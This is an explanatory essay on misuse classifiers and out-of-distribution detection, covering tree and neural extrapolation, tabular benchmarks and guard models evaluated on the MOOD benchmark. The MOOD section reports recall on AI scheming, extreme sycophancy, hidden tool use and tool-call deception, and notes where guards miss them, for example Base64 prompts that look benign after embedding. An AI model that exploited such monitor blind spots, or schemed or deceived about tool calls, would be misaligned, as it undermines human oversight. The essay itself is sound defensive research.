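A larger classifier head can fit the same labels in more ways, including by memorising exceptions to a shortcut. A larger pretrained model instead changes the features the head receives, before the developer supplies any labels. If those features represent harm more clearly, the classifier is less likely to rely on the shortcut.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose a better base model raises the accuracy of the sign of harm from 85% to 97%. A large head that uses this sign now has to memorise only 30 prompts, compared with 50 if it used the opening, so training should favour the sign of harm. Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this reasoning, because large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the shortcut was at least as clear a signal as the real cue.

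This explanation is still a hypothesis for misuse classifiers. A larger language model may also represent shortcuts, such as a dataset's style, more clearly, which would remove the benefit. That could be why Fomin's probes did no better on Llama-3.3-70B than on the 8B model. Or the larger model may contain better information about harm that Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning could extract but a linear probe reading one layer at one token can't.

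## How do tree-based and deep models differ on unfamiliar inputs?

Trees and neural networks differ most on inputs outside the range of their training data, where a tree's score stays constant and a neural network's score usually moves towards 0 or 1. But a lot of new misuse falls inside that range because it resembles ordinary use on every feature the classifier receives, and neither design has an obvious advantage there. Neither has performed consistently better in the few tests on changing data.

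### How a tree chooses its splits

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a tree for deciding whether a bank should approve a credit application. The tree rejects customers who already have a loan, then those with a balance below about 10,354, then those aged 26 or under, and approves the rest. Each test uses one feature, and the result of the last test leads to a leaf, which holds the tree's output.

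The usual training method chooses a question by trying every feature and threshold and keeping the split that best separates misuse from benign examples. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of misuse in a group. It is 0 if the group is all misuse or all benign, and 0.5 if it is evenly mixed.

Suppose a messaging platform has labelled 1,000 accounts, of which 200 send spam, and the only feature is the number of messages per hour.

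| Messages per hour | Accounts | Spam accounts | Share of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 750 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 11 to 30 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| More than 30 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |

The impurity of the whole set is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting at 30 gives two groups whose average impurity, weighted by size, is 0.109. Splitting at 10 gives 0.126, so the tree splits at 30 first and then splits the lower group at 10. Its three leaves give the scores 0.02, 0.30 and 0.85. Marton points out that this method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step even if a worse first split would have allowed better ones later.

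### Forests average, boosting adds

Single trees have high variance, since a slightly different training sample can change the first split and everything below it. A random forest reduces the variance by averaging many trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples and usually limited to a random subset of the features at each split. If each tree's score has variance v and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

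ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The random samples and features are there to lower ρ, which shrinks the first.

Gradient boosting instead builds up a total, F(x), one small tree at a time:

new F(x) = old F(x) + η·h(x)

Here h is the latest tree, η is a small number such as 0.1, and the score is σ(F(x)), where σ is the same squashing function as in logistic regression. Training fits each new tree to the current errors, y − σ(F(x)), where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise.

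In the spam example, boosting might start by giving every account a score of 0.2, the overall share of spam. The error is then 0.8 for spam accounts and −0.2 for the others. Among accounts that send more than 30 messages per hour, 85% of which are spam, the average error is 0.65. The first tree therefore adds 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 to their total, which raises their score from 0.200 to 0.211. (Popular boosting libraries also rescale each step, which makes it larger.) The score stops rising when it reaches 0.85, because the average error is then zero.

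### Beyond the last split

The table compares the single tree with two other classifiers of the same accounts. The first is a logistic regression with a total of −4 + 0.15x, where x is the number of messages per hour. The second is a very small neural network with the total

−4 + 0.3·max(0, x − 10) − 0.2·max(0, x − 30)

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU, and many neural networks consist of weighted sums with ReLUs between them.

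| Messages per hour | Tree | Logistic regression | Small ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Suppose no account in the training data sent more than 60 messages per hour. The tree gives an account that sends 5,000 the same score as one that sends 40, because both are above its last split. A forest or boosted ensemble behaves the same way, since an average or sum of constants is also constant. The logistic regression's total at 5,000 is 746, so its score differs from 1 by about 10^−324, even though the training data contained no account like this one.

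The ReLU network has bends at 10 and 30. After the second bend, its total rises by 0.1 for every extra message. Larger networks have many more bends in many dimensions, but the number is finite, so an input that moves far enough in one direction passes the last of them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if all the features of almost any input x are multiplied by a growing number α, the network's confidence in one class tends to 1. Beyond the last bend in the network's piecewise linear function, the difference between the scores for any two classes is a straight line, a + bα, which grows without limit unless b is exactly zero. The class it favours can be benign as easily as misuse. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not solve the problem, and neither does letting the classifier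 abstain when its confidence is low, because its confidence on these inputs is extremely high.

The theorem doesn't specify how far away the straight line begins, but in practice it can begin very close to the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to their predictions just outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. Xu and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, that the slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t.

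Xu and colleagues showed that the networks' straight-line extrapolations are correct if the real pattern is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. They link the coverage condition to shortcuts. If the training images show camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, so the data leave some directions uncovered.

### When the difference changes the outcome

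If an account that sends 5,000 messages per hour is a spammer, the logistic regression's extra confidence does no harm. But the account could also be a company's outage alert service. If the platform automatically blocks accounts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator, the alert service would go to a moderator under the tree's score but be blocked under the logistic regression's or the network's.

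Extrapolation can also hide misuse if the classifier uses a second feature. Say the logistic regression's total is −4 + 0.15x − 0.002a, where x is messages sent per hour and a is the account's age in days, and no account in the training data is older than 1,000 days. An account of that age sending 40 messages per hour has a total of 0 and a score of 0.5. If a spammer takes over a ten-year-old account and sends messages at the same rate, the total is −5.3 and the score is 0.005, because the account's extreme age outweighs the evidence of spam. A tree can't have learned a split above 1,000 days, so it would give both accounts the same score. An attacker who notices that old accounts get through can buy more of them.

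Developers can get the tree's behaviour from any model by clipping the inputs. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for every model they compared in *OmniTabBench*, replacing the top and bottom 5% of values in most numerical columns with the values at those limits. If the upper limit for messages per hour were 60, the first logistic regression would treat 5,000 as 60 and return a score of 0.993, which is still high but stops growing once x passes 60.

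Hein and colleagues describe how radial basis function (RBF) networks become less confident far from their training data without any clipping. An RBF network adds up functions that are centred on training examples and fade with distance, so a two-class network of this kind gives a distant input a score near 0.5. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to make low-confidence predictions on images of noise. This lowered the networks' confidence on some unrelated images too, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

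Suppose a new group of fraudsters writes personally to a few victims at a time, sending only two messages per hour. Their message rate looks like that of normal users, so all three classifiers give them a score of 0.02. Clipping wouldn't change these inputs because they are well inside the training range, and a model that becomes unsure only far from its training data would be no less confident about them. To catch these accounts, the platform would need a feature on which they differ from ordinary users, such as the text of the messages, and labelled examples or other information about what the difference means.

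### Why trees led on tabular data

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, where each column has its own meaning, such as a count, a date or a category. Tree-based models were long the usual choice for such data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with up to 10,000 training examples. They tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset, and the trees stayed ahead however much the networks were tuned. They then altered the datasets to find out why, and identified three reasons.

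**Irregular patterns.** In one experiment, smoothing the training labels so that similar examples had similar labels made the trees markedly less accurate, even when the smoothing was slight. It barely affected the networks, which suggests that they had not been learning the irregular details. Misuse data can easily contain such details. If a platform limits accounts to 60 messages per hour, spammers might send 59, so the share of spam is high between 55 and 60 but low at 45, where the busiest honest users are. A tree can isolate that band with one or two splits, whereas a network tends to spread the high scores over neighbouring values.

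Removing the least important half of the features hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees, so much of a typical table is of little use for prediction. Adding features filled with random numbers hurt ordinary networks more than trees, and removing uninformative features narrowed the gap between them.

**Meaningful columns.** The researchers also rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of all the columns. For example, a rotation could turn two features, m and a, into (m + a)/√2 and (m − a)/√2. This loses no information, and it makes no difference to an ordinary network, whose first layer already computes weighted sums of the features. But a tree that needed one split on m needs many splits on the two mixtures to approximate the same boundary. After random rotations, the networks were more accurate than the trees.

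The second and third reasons are connected, because a method that ignores the original columns has to rediscover them before it can discard the useless ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of examples any such method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

All of these results come from test data with the same distribution as the training data, and an advantage on such data may not last when the data change. If the platform raises its limit to 100 messages per hour and the spammers move to 99, a tree that has learned the narrow band below 60 gives them whatever score it learned for the few accounts above that band.

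### Where the contest stands

Neural networks have since caught up. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) kept the 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons that met their standards. They tested 16 types of model, with up to 201 settings for each. CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, came first when each model used its single best setting. When each model instead combined several settings in a weighted average, the neural network TabM came first, followed by LightGBM (boosted trees), RealMLP (a neural network) and CatBoost. An ensemble of different model types did better than any one type.

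TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, performed best on smaller datasets. Its developers pretrained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table's labelled rows and a row to classify, the network predicts the label without further training. The version in TabArena accepts at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, and it led by a large margin on the 33 datasets within these limits. Several researchers behind TabArena also helped develop models in the comparison, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2. They publish their code and update the leaderboard as new models appear, so the ranking may change.

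Jiang and colleagues used far more datasets (3,030) but ran every model with its default settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, they compared the best result from each family of models.

| Family | Share of datasets on which it did best | Average rows in those datasets | Average share of category columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 | 44% |
| Neural networks | 33.9% | 8,260 | 57% |
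| TabPFN | 34.5% | 2,773 | 37% |

Boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN are nearly tied, but the comparison is unfair to TabPFN. It had only one entry, while the other two groups each had several and were represented by whichever scored best on the test data.

Boosted trees tended to win on datasets with more skewed features, where a few values are much larger than the rest. Counts of messages or payments are often skewed this way. Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to trees using only the order of the values. For example, a tree can separate accounts that send more than 30 messages from the rest equally well if the platform records the logarithm of the count. However, before giving the data to any model, the researchers had already transformed the numerical columns in a way that removes most of the skew, so the explanation may be different.

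Neither benchmark tests models on unfamiliar inputs. TabArena excludes datasets with distribution shift, and OmniTabBench splits every dataset at random. Their results are good evidence about which models a fraud or spam team should try on next week's traffic, but only weak evidence about which models will suit the traffic it sees next year.

### Tests on later data

TableShift, a 2023 benchmark, consists of 15 two-class tasks in which the test data come from a different domain from the training data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that many methods designed to help image classifiers cope with such shifts worked poorly on tables. Similarly, in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's image experiments, methods designed for new domains hardly improved on ordinary training.

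Cai and Ye's experiments use TabReD, a collection of eight datasets with timestamped rows, some of them from a company's products. Models train on older rows and are tested on newer ones. The TabReD paper had found that simple neural networks were relatively robust to the passage of time, while networks that classify a row by looking up similar training rows did much worse than their results on randomly split data suggested. When Cai and Ye repeated the experiment, TabM was the best model, and the lookup networks did worse than the tree-based models.

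Cai and Ye then changed only how they split the older rows into training and validation sets. TabReD trains on the oldest rows and validates on the most recent, which imitates the real task of predicting the future. They instead chose the validation rows at random from the whole period before the test. This improved the results, most of all for the lookup networks, and brought the ranking closer to the usual one for randomly split data.

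Cai and Ye give two explanations. First, using the most recent rows for validation leaves a gap between the training data and the test period. When they kept the validation and test rows fixed and trained on rows closer to the test period, the models did better around the start of that period. Second, the validation rows can misrepresent the coming shift. If their distance from the training rows differs from that of the test rows, settings that work for one may not work for the other. Random validation made results less stable, so Cai and Ye designed a time-ordered split that reduces both problems and does about as well as random validation.

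Whether trees or networks rank higher under shift can depend on how the developer chose the validation data. Neural networks are particularly sensitive to this choice, because developers use validation data to decide when to stop training. The test set must still come from a later period, since a random one would hide the shift. TabReD can't show which design would detect new fraud better, because it has only eight datasets and no one was trying to evade the models.

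### When features go missing

A feature can also disappear after training, for example if a platform stops recording account age or attackers start using an interface that doesn't collect it. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated this on 12 datasets by removing features at test time and filling the gaps with the feature's average in the training data, or its most common value if the feature was categorical. The table shows some of the results for the four datasets with two classes, with models ranked out of 24.

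| Model | Rank, all features | Rank, 40% of features missing | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (lookup network) | 1 | 24 | 27% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 2 | 4 | 11% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3 | 23 | 22% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 5 | 21 | 19% |
| TabPFN, first version | 7 | 13 | 12% |
| Ordinary neural network | 13 | 7 | 6% |
| UniPredict (language model adapted to tables) | 15 | 2 | 4% |
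| NODE (neural network) | 22 | 20 | 3% |

XGBoost and LightGBM fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, and the ordinary neural network overtook them. CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees, fell only from second place to fourth, so using boosted trees doesn't by itself determine how far a model falls.

The fall in accuracy is a poor guide to which model to use. NODE lost the least accuracy of these eight models but still ranked 20th, because its accuracy was so low to begin with. On the four datasets where the task was to predict a number, CatBoost's error rose by 64% with 40% of the features missing, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. CatBoost still ranked first and the network tenth, presumably because CatBoost started with a much smaller error.

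Filling in missing values with the average may be especially harmful to trees. In the spam example, most accounts send a few messages per hour and some send dozens, so the average might be 12. Few accounts send about 12, but if the count is missing, every account lands in the middle leaf and scores 0.30. In a weighted sum, by contrast, replacing a feature with its average leaves the average total unchanged. These results don't include boosted-tree libraries' own methods for handling missing values, so trees may do better in a real system than in this test.

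### Counts, files and text

The reasons Grinsztajn and colleagues found for trees' advantage all apply to misuse classifiers that use counts and metadata. Messages per hour, account age and the number of failed payments each mean something on their own, and a platform may record hundreds of such features, most of them useless for detecting any particular kind of fraud. Malware classifiers can use similar features of a file, such as its size or the system functions it calls. Trees are also quick to train, which helps when a team has to retrain often.

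Raw text has no columns with a fixed meaning for a tree to split on, because the seventeenth word of one prompt has no particular relation to the seventeenth word of another. A developer can use word counts as columns instead, but a tree that has learned to split on "ransomware" gets no help from that split when a prompt only describes a program that encrypts files and demands payment. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic difference between text and tabular data. Deep networks learn useful features directly from raw text, while models for tables depend heavily on features that people have designed.

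A text embedding turns a prompt into a row of numbers, which a tree can use. But the individual numbers usually have no meaning on their own, so the data resemble the rotated tables on which trees lost their lead. Suppose an embedding has 384 numbers, as in Reflex-Guard, and a prompt is misuse exactly when their sum is positive. If the numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the best split on any one of them classifies about 52% of prompts correctly. A logistic regression can represent the rule exactly by giving every number the same weight, while a tree ensemble needs a very large number of splits to approximate it. Real embeddings are less extreme, because some of their numbers are more informative than others.

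This argument suggests that logistic regression should do better than trees on embeddings, as it did on the Arabic prompts in the NYUAD study. Yet Ayub and Majumdar found that random forests did much better at detecting prompt injections. The attacks in their data may form many separate clusters that no single weighted sum can pick out. Their random split may also have put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test data. A forest with deep trees can memorise small regions around its training examples, so it would benefit more from such copies than logistic regression would. In that case, its advantage would shrink or disappear on prompts from an unseen source.

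Ayub and Majumdar's test can't distinguish between these explanations, because all its prompts came from the same pool. A more informative comparison would repeat Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out procedure with a random forest, boosted trees and a logistic regression on the same embeddings. A foundation model such as TabPFNv2 could be included only with a smaller training set. An embedding of 384 numbers is within its limit of 500 features, but Ayub and Majumdar's roughly 374,000 training prompts far exceed its limit of 10,000 rows.

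The difference in extrapolation matters much less for embeddings than for counts. Many embedding models scale every text's vector to the same length, so no prompt can be as far from the others as 5,000 messages per hour is from 60. Hein and colleagues' theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to these embeddings. New attacks are more likely to resemble the slow, careful spammer. Ahmed and colleagues found that Base64 prompts look benign after embedding. A tree and a neural network that had both learned to pass prompts in that region would let the attack through.

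## Can a system recognise that an input is unlike its training data?

Systems can do this to some extent. A guard model estimates whether an input is harmful, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether the training data contained anything like it. OOD detectors catch some misuse that guard models miss, but they also flag harmless inputs that are new, which might include a wedding speech in Swahili, and they don't help with familiar misuse, such as a plain request for ransomware.

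### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed taking the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label k,

s(x) = max p(k|x)

and treating inputs with a low value as unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and considers the method a baseline that is still hard to beat.

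For a misuse classifier with two labels, the highest probability is the larger of the misuse score p and 1 − p. A question about how the Equifax breach worked might score 0.5 because it is ambiguous. Its highest probability is then only 0.5, so it counts as unfamiliar even if the training data contain hundreds of similar questions. A new kind of attack that scores 0.02 has a highest probability of 0.98 and counts as familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods confuse uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about where the input came from. ReLU networks make this worse because they can assign a label a probability close to 1 even when the input is far from their training data.

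With only two labels, this detector also adds no information beyond the misuse score, because flagging low-confidence inputs is the same as reviewing those that score near 0.5, which a cascade can already do.

Another approach is to train several classifiers and look for inputs on which they disagree. Feng and colleagues, who created the MOOD benchmark of unfamiliar failures, trained five guards and used the highest of their scores:

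S(x) = max(S₁(x), …, S₅(x))

Taking the highest score from five guards helps only if the guards make different mistakes. If each independently missed 60% of a new kind of attack, all five would miss only about 8% (0.6⁵), but if they always made the same mistakes, they would still miss 60%. Feng and colleagues found that the five guards' outputs were highly correlated, perhaps because all five came from the same pretrained model. The ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below the single guard's 38.8%. Recall can fall because taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, which pushes up the threshold.

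### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages, and treated high perplexity as a sign that a conversation was unlike its training conversations. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

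Because perplexity averages over tokens, it works best when the whole text is unusual. Suppose the model gives each token in a 200-token conversation a probability of 0.25, so the perplexity is 4. If half the tokens have a probability of 0.05 instead, as might happen when an assistant flatters the user throughout, perplexity rises to 8.9. If only five tokens are odd, each with a probability of 0.001, it rises to 4.6, which an ordinary conversation on an unusual subject might also reach. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage payment calculator, but very few of the tokens have high perplexity.

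Unfamiliar inputs can also be easy to predict. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models gave unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average of the training data, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. If f is the input's list of activations, μ is the average, and C is the covariance matrix, which records each feature's variance and how the features vary together, then

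d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ) )

For uncorrelated features, this means dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance, adding up the results and taking the square root. Take two such features, with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the average in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are

d(3, 0) = √(9 / 4) = 1.5

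d(0, 3) = √(9 / 0.25) = 6

A value of 3 is unremarkable for the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 2, but extreme for the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

This adjustment can make a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance.

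*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates a separate average for each class and judges how unfamiliar an input is by its distance to the nearest average. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this with safe and unsafe prompts, so a familiar attack doesn't count as unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues used only one average, taken over safe conversations.

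*MahaVar* (2026) explains that the method assumes the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose the safe examples instead form two tight clusters around (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so an input there has a distance of 0 even though no training example is near it. *MahaVar* builds on a variant called Mahalanobis++, which first scales every activation vector to the same length so that the assumption fits better.

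A second problem is that variation in features irrelevant to a new attack can hide changes in the relevant ones. With 4,096 independent features, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A displacement like that of (0, 3), which stood out in two dimensions, adds only 36. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. Keeping only the combinations of features most useful for detecting a particular new dataset raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one new dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without examples of what they want to detect.

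The activations may also lack the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using Mahalanobis distance. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that separate cats from dogs. A guard trained only to separate known attacks from safe requests may represent a new attack much as it represents a safe request.

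On MOOD, the guard's activations worked better than those of the original pretrained model. Average recall was 44.8% when Feng and colleagues calculated the distance using the guard's last-token activations, and 39.4% when they used the pretrained model's. Ganguly and colleagues argue that pretrained activations often work better, because fine-tuning breaks up clusters of related text and leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs can go undetected.

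### Adding a detector to a guard

Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of score in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The weight λ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores (before squashing) were much smaller. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. They didn't use the unfamiliar failures to choose λ, so those remained a fair test. To add both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score, they first put the two on a common scale and averaged them.

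The table shows recall for the guard built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of conversation | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
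| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Tool-call deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The most important gain for misuse is on jailbreaks, from 46% to 70%. On the seven excluded kinds alone, adding both detectors raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Recall on insecure code and the two tool failures stayed below 10% with every combination. Perplexity did little to detect the tool failures because few of their tokens are unusual. But when Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard, the tool and code conversations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations fell. Mahalanobis distance brought its largest relative gains on these failures, but recall had started near zero.

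Adding the scores may be part of the problem. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the system flags totals above 4.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and safe | −3 | 60 | 3 |
| New jailbreak | −1 | 75 | 6.5 |
| Deception about a tool | −8 | 75 | −0.5 |

The last two conversations are equally unfamiliar, but the guard scores tool calls as so clearly safe that its score cancels the detector's. Flagging a conversation when either score exceeds its own threshold would prevent this, but the guard and the detector would have to share the 1% allowance for false alarms, so each would need a stricter threshold.

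The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a product can tolerate. When Feng and colleagues let 0.5% of familiar safe conversations be flagged, adding both detectors raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the appendix with these results gives averages of 43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both detectors, slightly lower than those in the main table.

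### A small guard with detectors against a large guard

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard without them. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring.

The small guard's lead comes entirely from scheming, which it detected better than the large guard even before the detectors were added. Excluding scheming, the large guard leads by 37.6% to 35.7%. The result also doesn't hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone reached 40.4%.

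Detectors can help large guards too, though not reliably. Adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the average for the largest Qwen guard from 36.0% to 43.5%, but for the largest Gemma guard only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Mahalanobis distance takes very little extra computation because the guard has already computed the activations. Perplexity needs a second language model, which in these experiments was the same size as the guard.

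### False alarms on harmless novelty

The Gemma 2 9B guard alone flagged none of MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4% of them. Perplexity alone flagged 10.9%. Feng and colleagues also prompted a general model to rate how certain it was about whether a conversation was safe. Adding this rating to the guard's score raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, though on the smallest Qwen model it slightly reduced recall.

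The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the mean and covariance. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The earlier two-feature example shows how a few examples can have such a large effect. The point (0, 30) starts at a distance of 60. If 1% of the training data lies at that point, the variance of the second feature rises from 0.25 to about 9.2, and the distance falls to about 10. But the distance of (0, −30) also falls from 60 to about 10, although none of the new examples are near it. Adding the examples makes the detector less sensitive to everything that differs from the training data along the same line.

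That includes harmful conversations in Swahili. Once Swahili is familiar, detecting a harmful request in it depends much more on the guard, which had previously flagged nothing in Swahili. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the stable average recall doesn't show whether the repair made them easier to miss.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can very easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless, but one language is weak evidence for this. The Swahili conversations probably all differ from the training data in much the same way, which is why 20 examples help so much. Harmless new inputs in general have no such common feature. They include other languages, new file formats, specialist jargon and new uses of a product, and someone has to find and check each kind. Developers could deal with the most common kinds this way, but many rare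 ones will always remain. Even for Swahili, the remaining false positive rate of 7.6% is more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations.

Ganguly and colleagues are more optimistic. Their system, T3, treats safety purely as OOD detection and uses no harmful training examples. It converts each prompt to embeddings with three models, measures how the prompt sits among its nearest neighbours in about 40,000 safe texts, and flags the prompt if these measurements are unusual. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, T3 caught 95% of the tweets while flagging 2.0% of safe texts, whereas the best competing method flagged 75.2% of safe texts. They report that a version trained only on English works in more than 14 languages.

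These results may overstate how well T3 recognises harm. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, but the safe ones came from a held-out part of T3's own corpus of instructions and answers. A detector could therefore do well by telling tweets from instructions, or other languages from English, just as Fomin's probes could do well by recognising the source dataset. To show that T3 accepts harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds, researchers have to test it on such inputs. Ganguly and colleagues do report 75% fewer false refusals on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) criticises earlier studies that separated benign from malicious prompts by their activations, because their benign prompts varied little.

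### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether a detector trained only on familiar inputs can approach the lowest achievable error as its training data grow. In their setup, a share α of future inputs comes from a new distribution and the rest from the familiar one. The training data contain no information about the new distribution or α.

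A system generally can't tell whether an input is unlike its training data if the distributions of familiar and new inputs overlap. Suppose one question about resetting passwords makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of new ones, and all other inputs are easy to tell apart. If a fraction α of all inputs are new, treating the question as familiar gives an error rate of 0.5α, and treating it as new gives 0.2(1 − α).

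| Share of new inputs, α | Error if treated as familiar | Error if treated as new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% |

The better choice changes with α, but the training data are the same in both cases, so no method can always learn the right one. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUC, which doesn't depend on α or a threshold.

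Detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions of familiar and new inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between examples, and an input that falls in a gap could be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something new. Fang and colleagues proved that this makes detection unlearnable for typical families of detectors with finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap.

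A system can recognise unfamiliar inputs if they are all more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The developer can then have it accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is learnable under this condition, although the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. They found that smooth distributions can also make detection learnable, but that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough by itself.

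Much misuse violates the distance condition. An employee and an impostor can send the same question about access to a vendor database, and no detector that receives only the text can tell them apart. The system would need other information, such as the sender's account history. The fraudsters who send only two messages an hour present a similar problem if message rate is the detector's only feature.

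These theorems are about guarantees that hold for every distribution in a large set, so they don't contradict MOOD's better recall on particular jailbreaks. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere and will need different ones for different situations. Even a perfect OOD detector would only identify new inputs, and the system would still have to decide whether they were harmful.

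### What to do with an unfamiliar input

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmless but unlike the training data and 100 are a new kind of misuse. If a detector flags 90% of each of these two groups, it flags 9,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, ignoring false alarms on familiar requests.

Blocking them all means refusing 100 harmless requests for every harmful one stopped. This may be acceptable if the harmful requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they are for spam. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that extra false alarms may be worth it to catch catastrophic failures.

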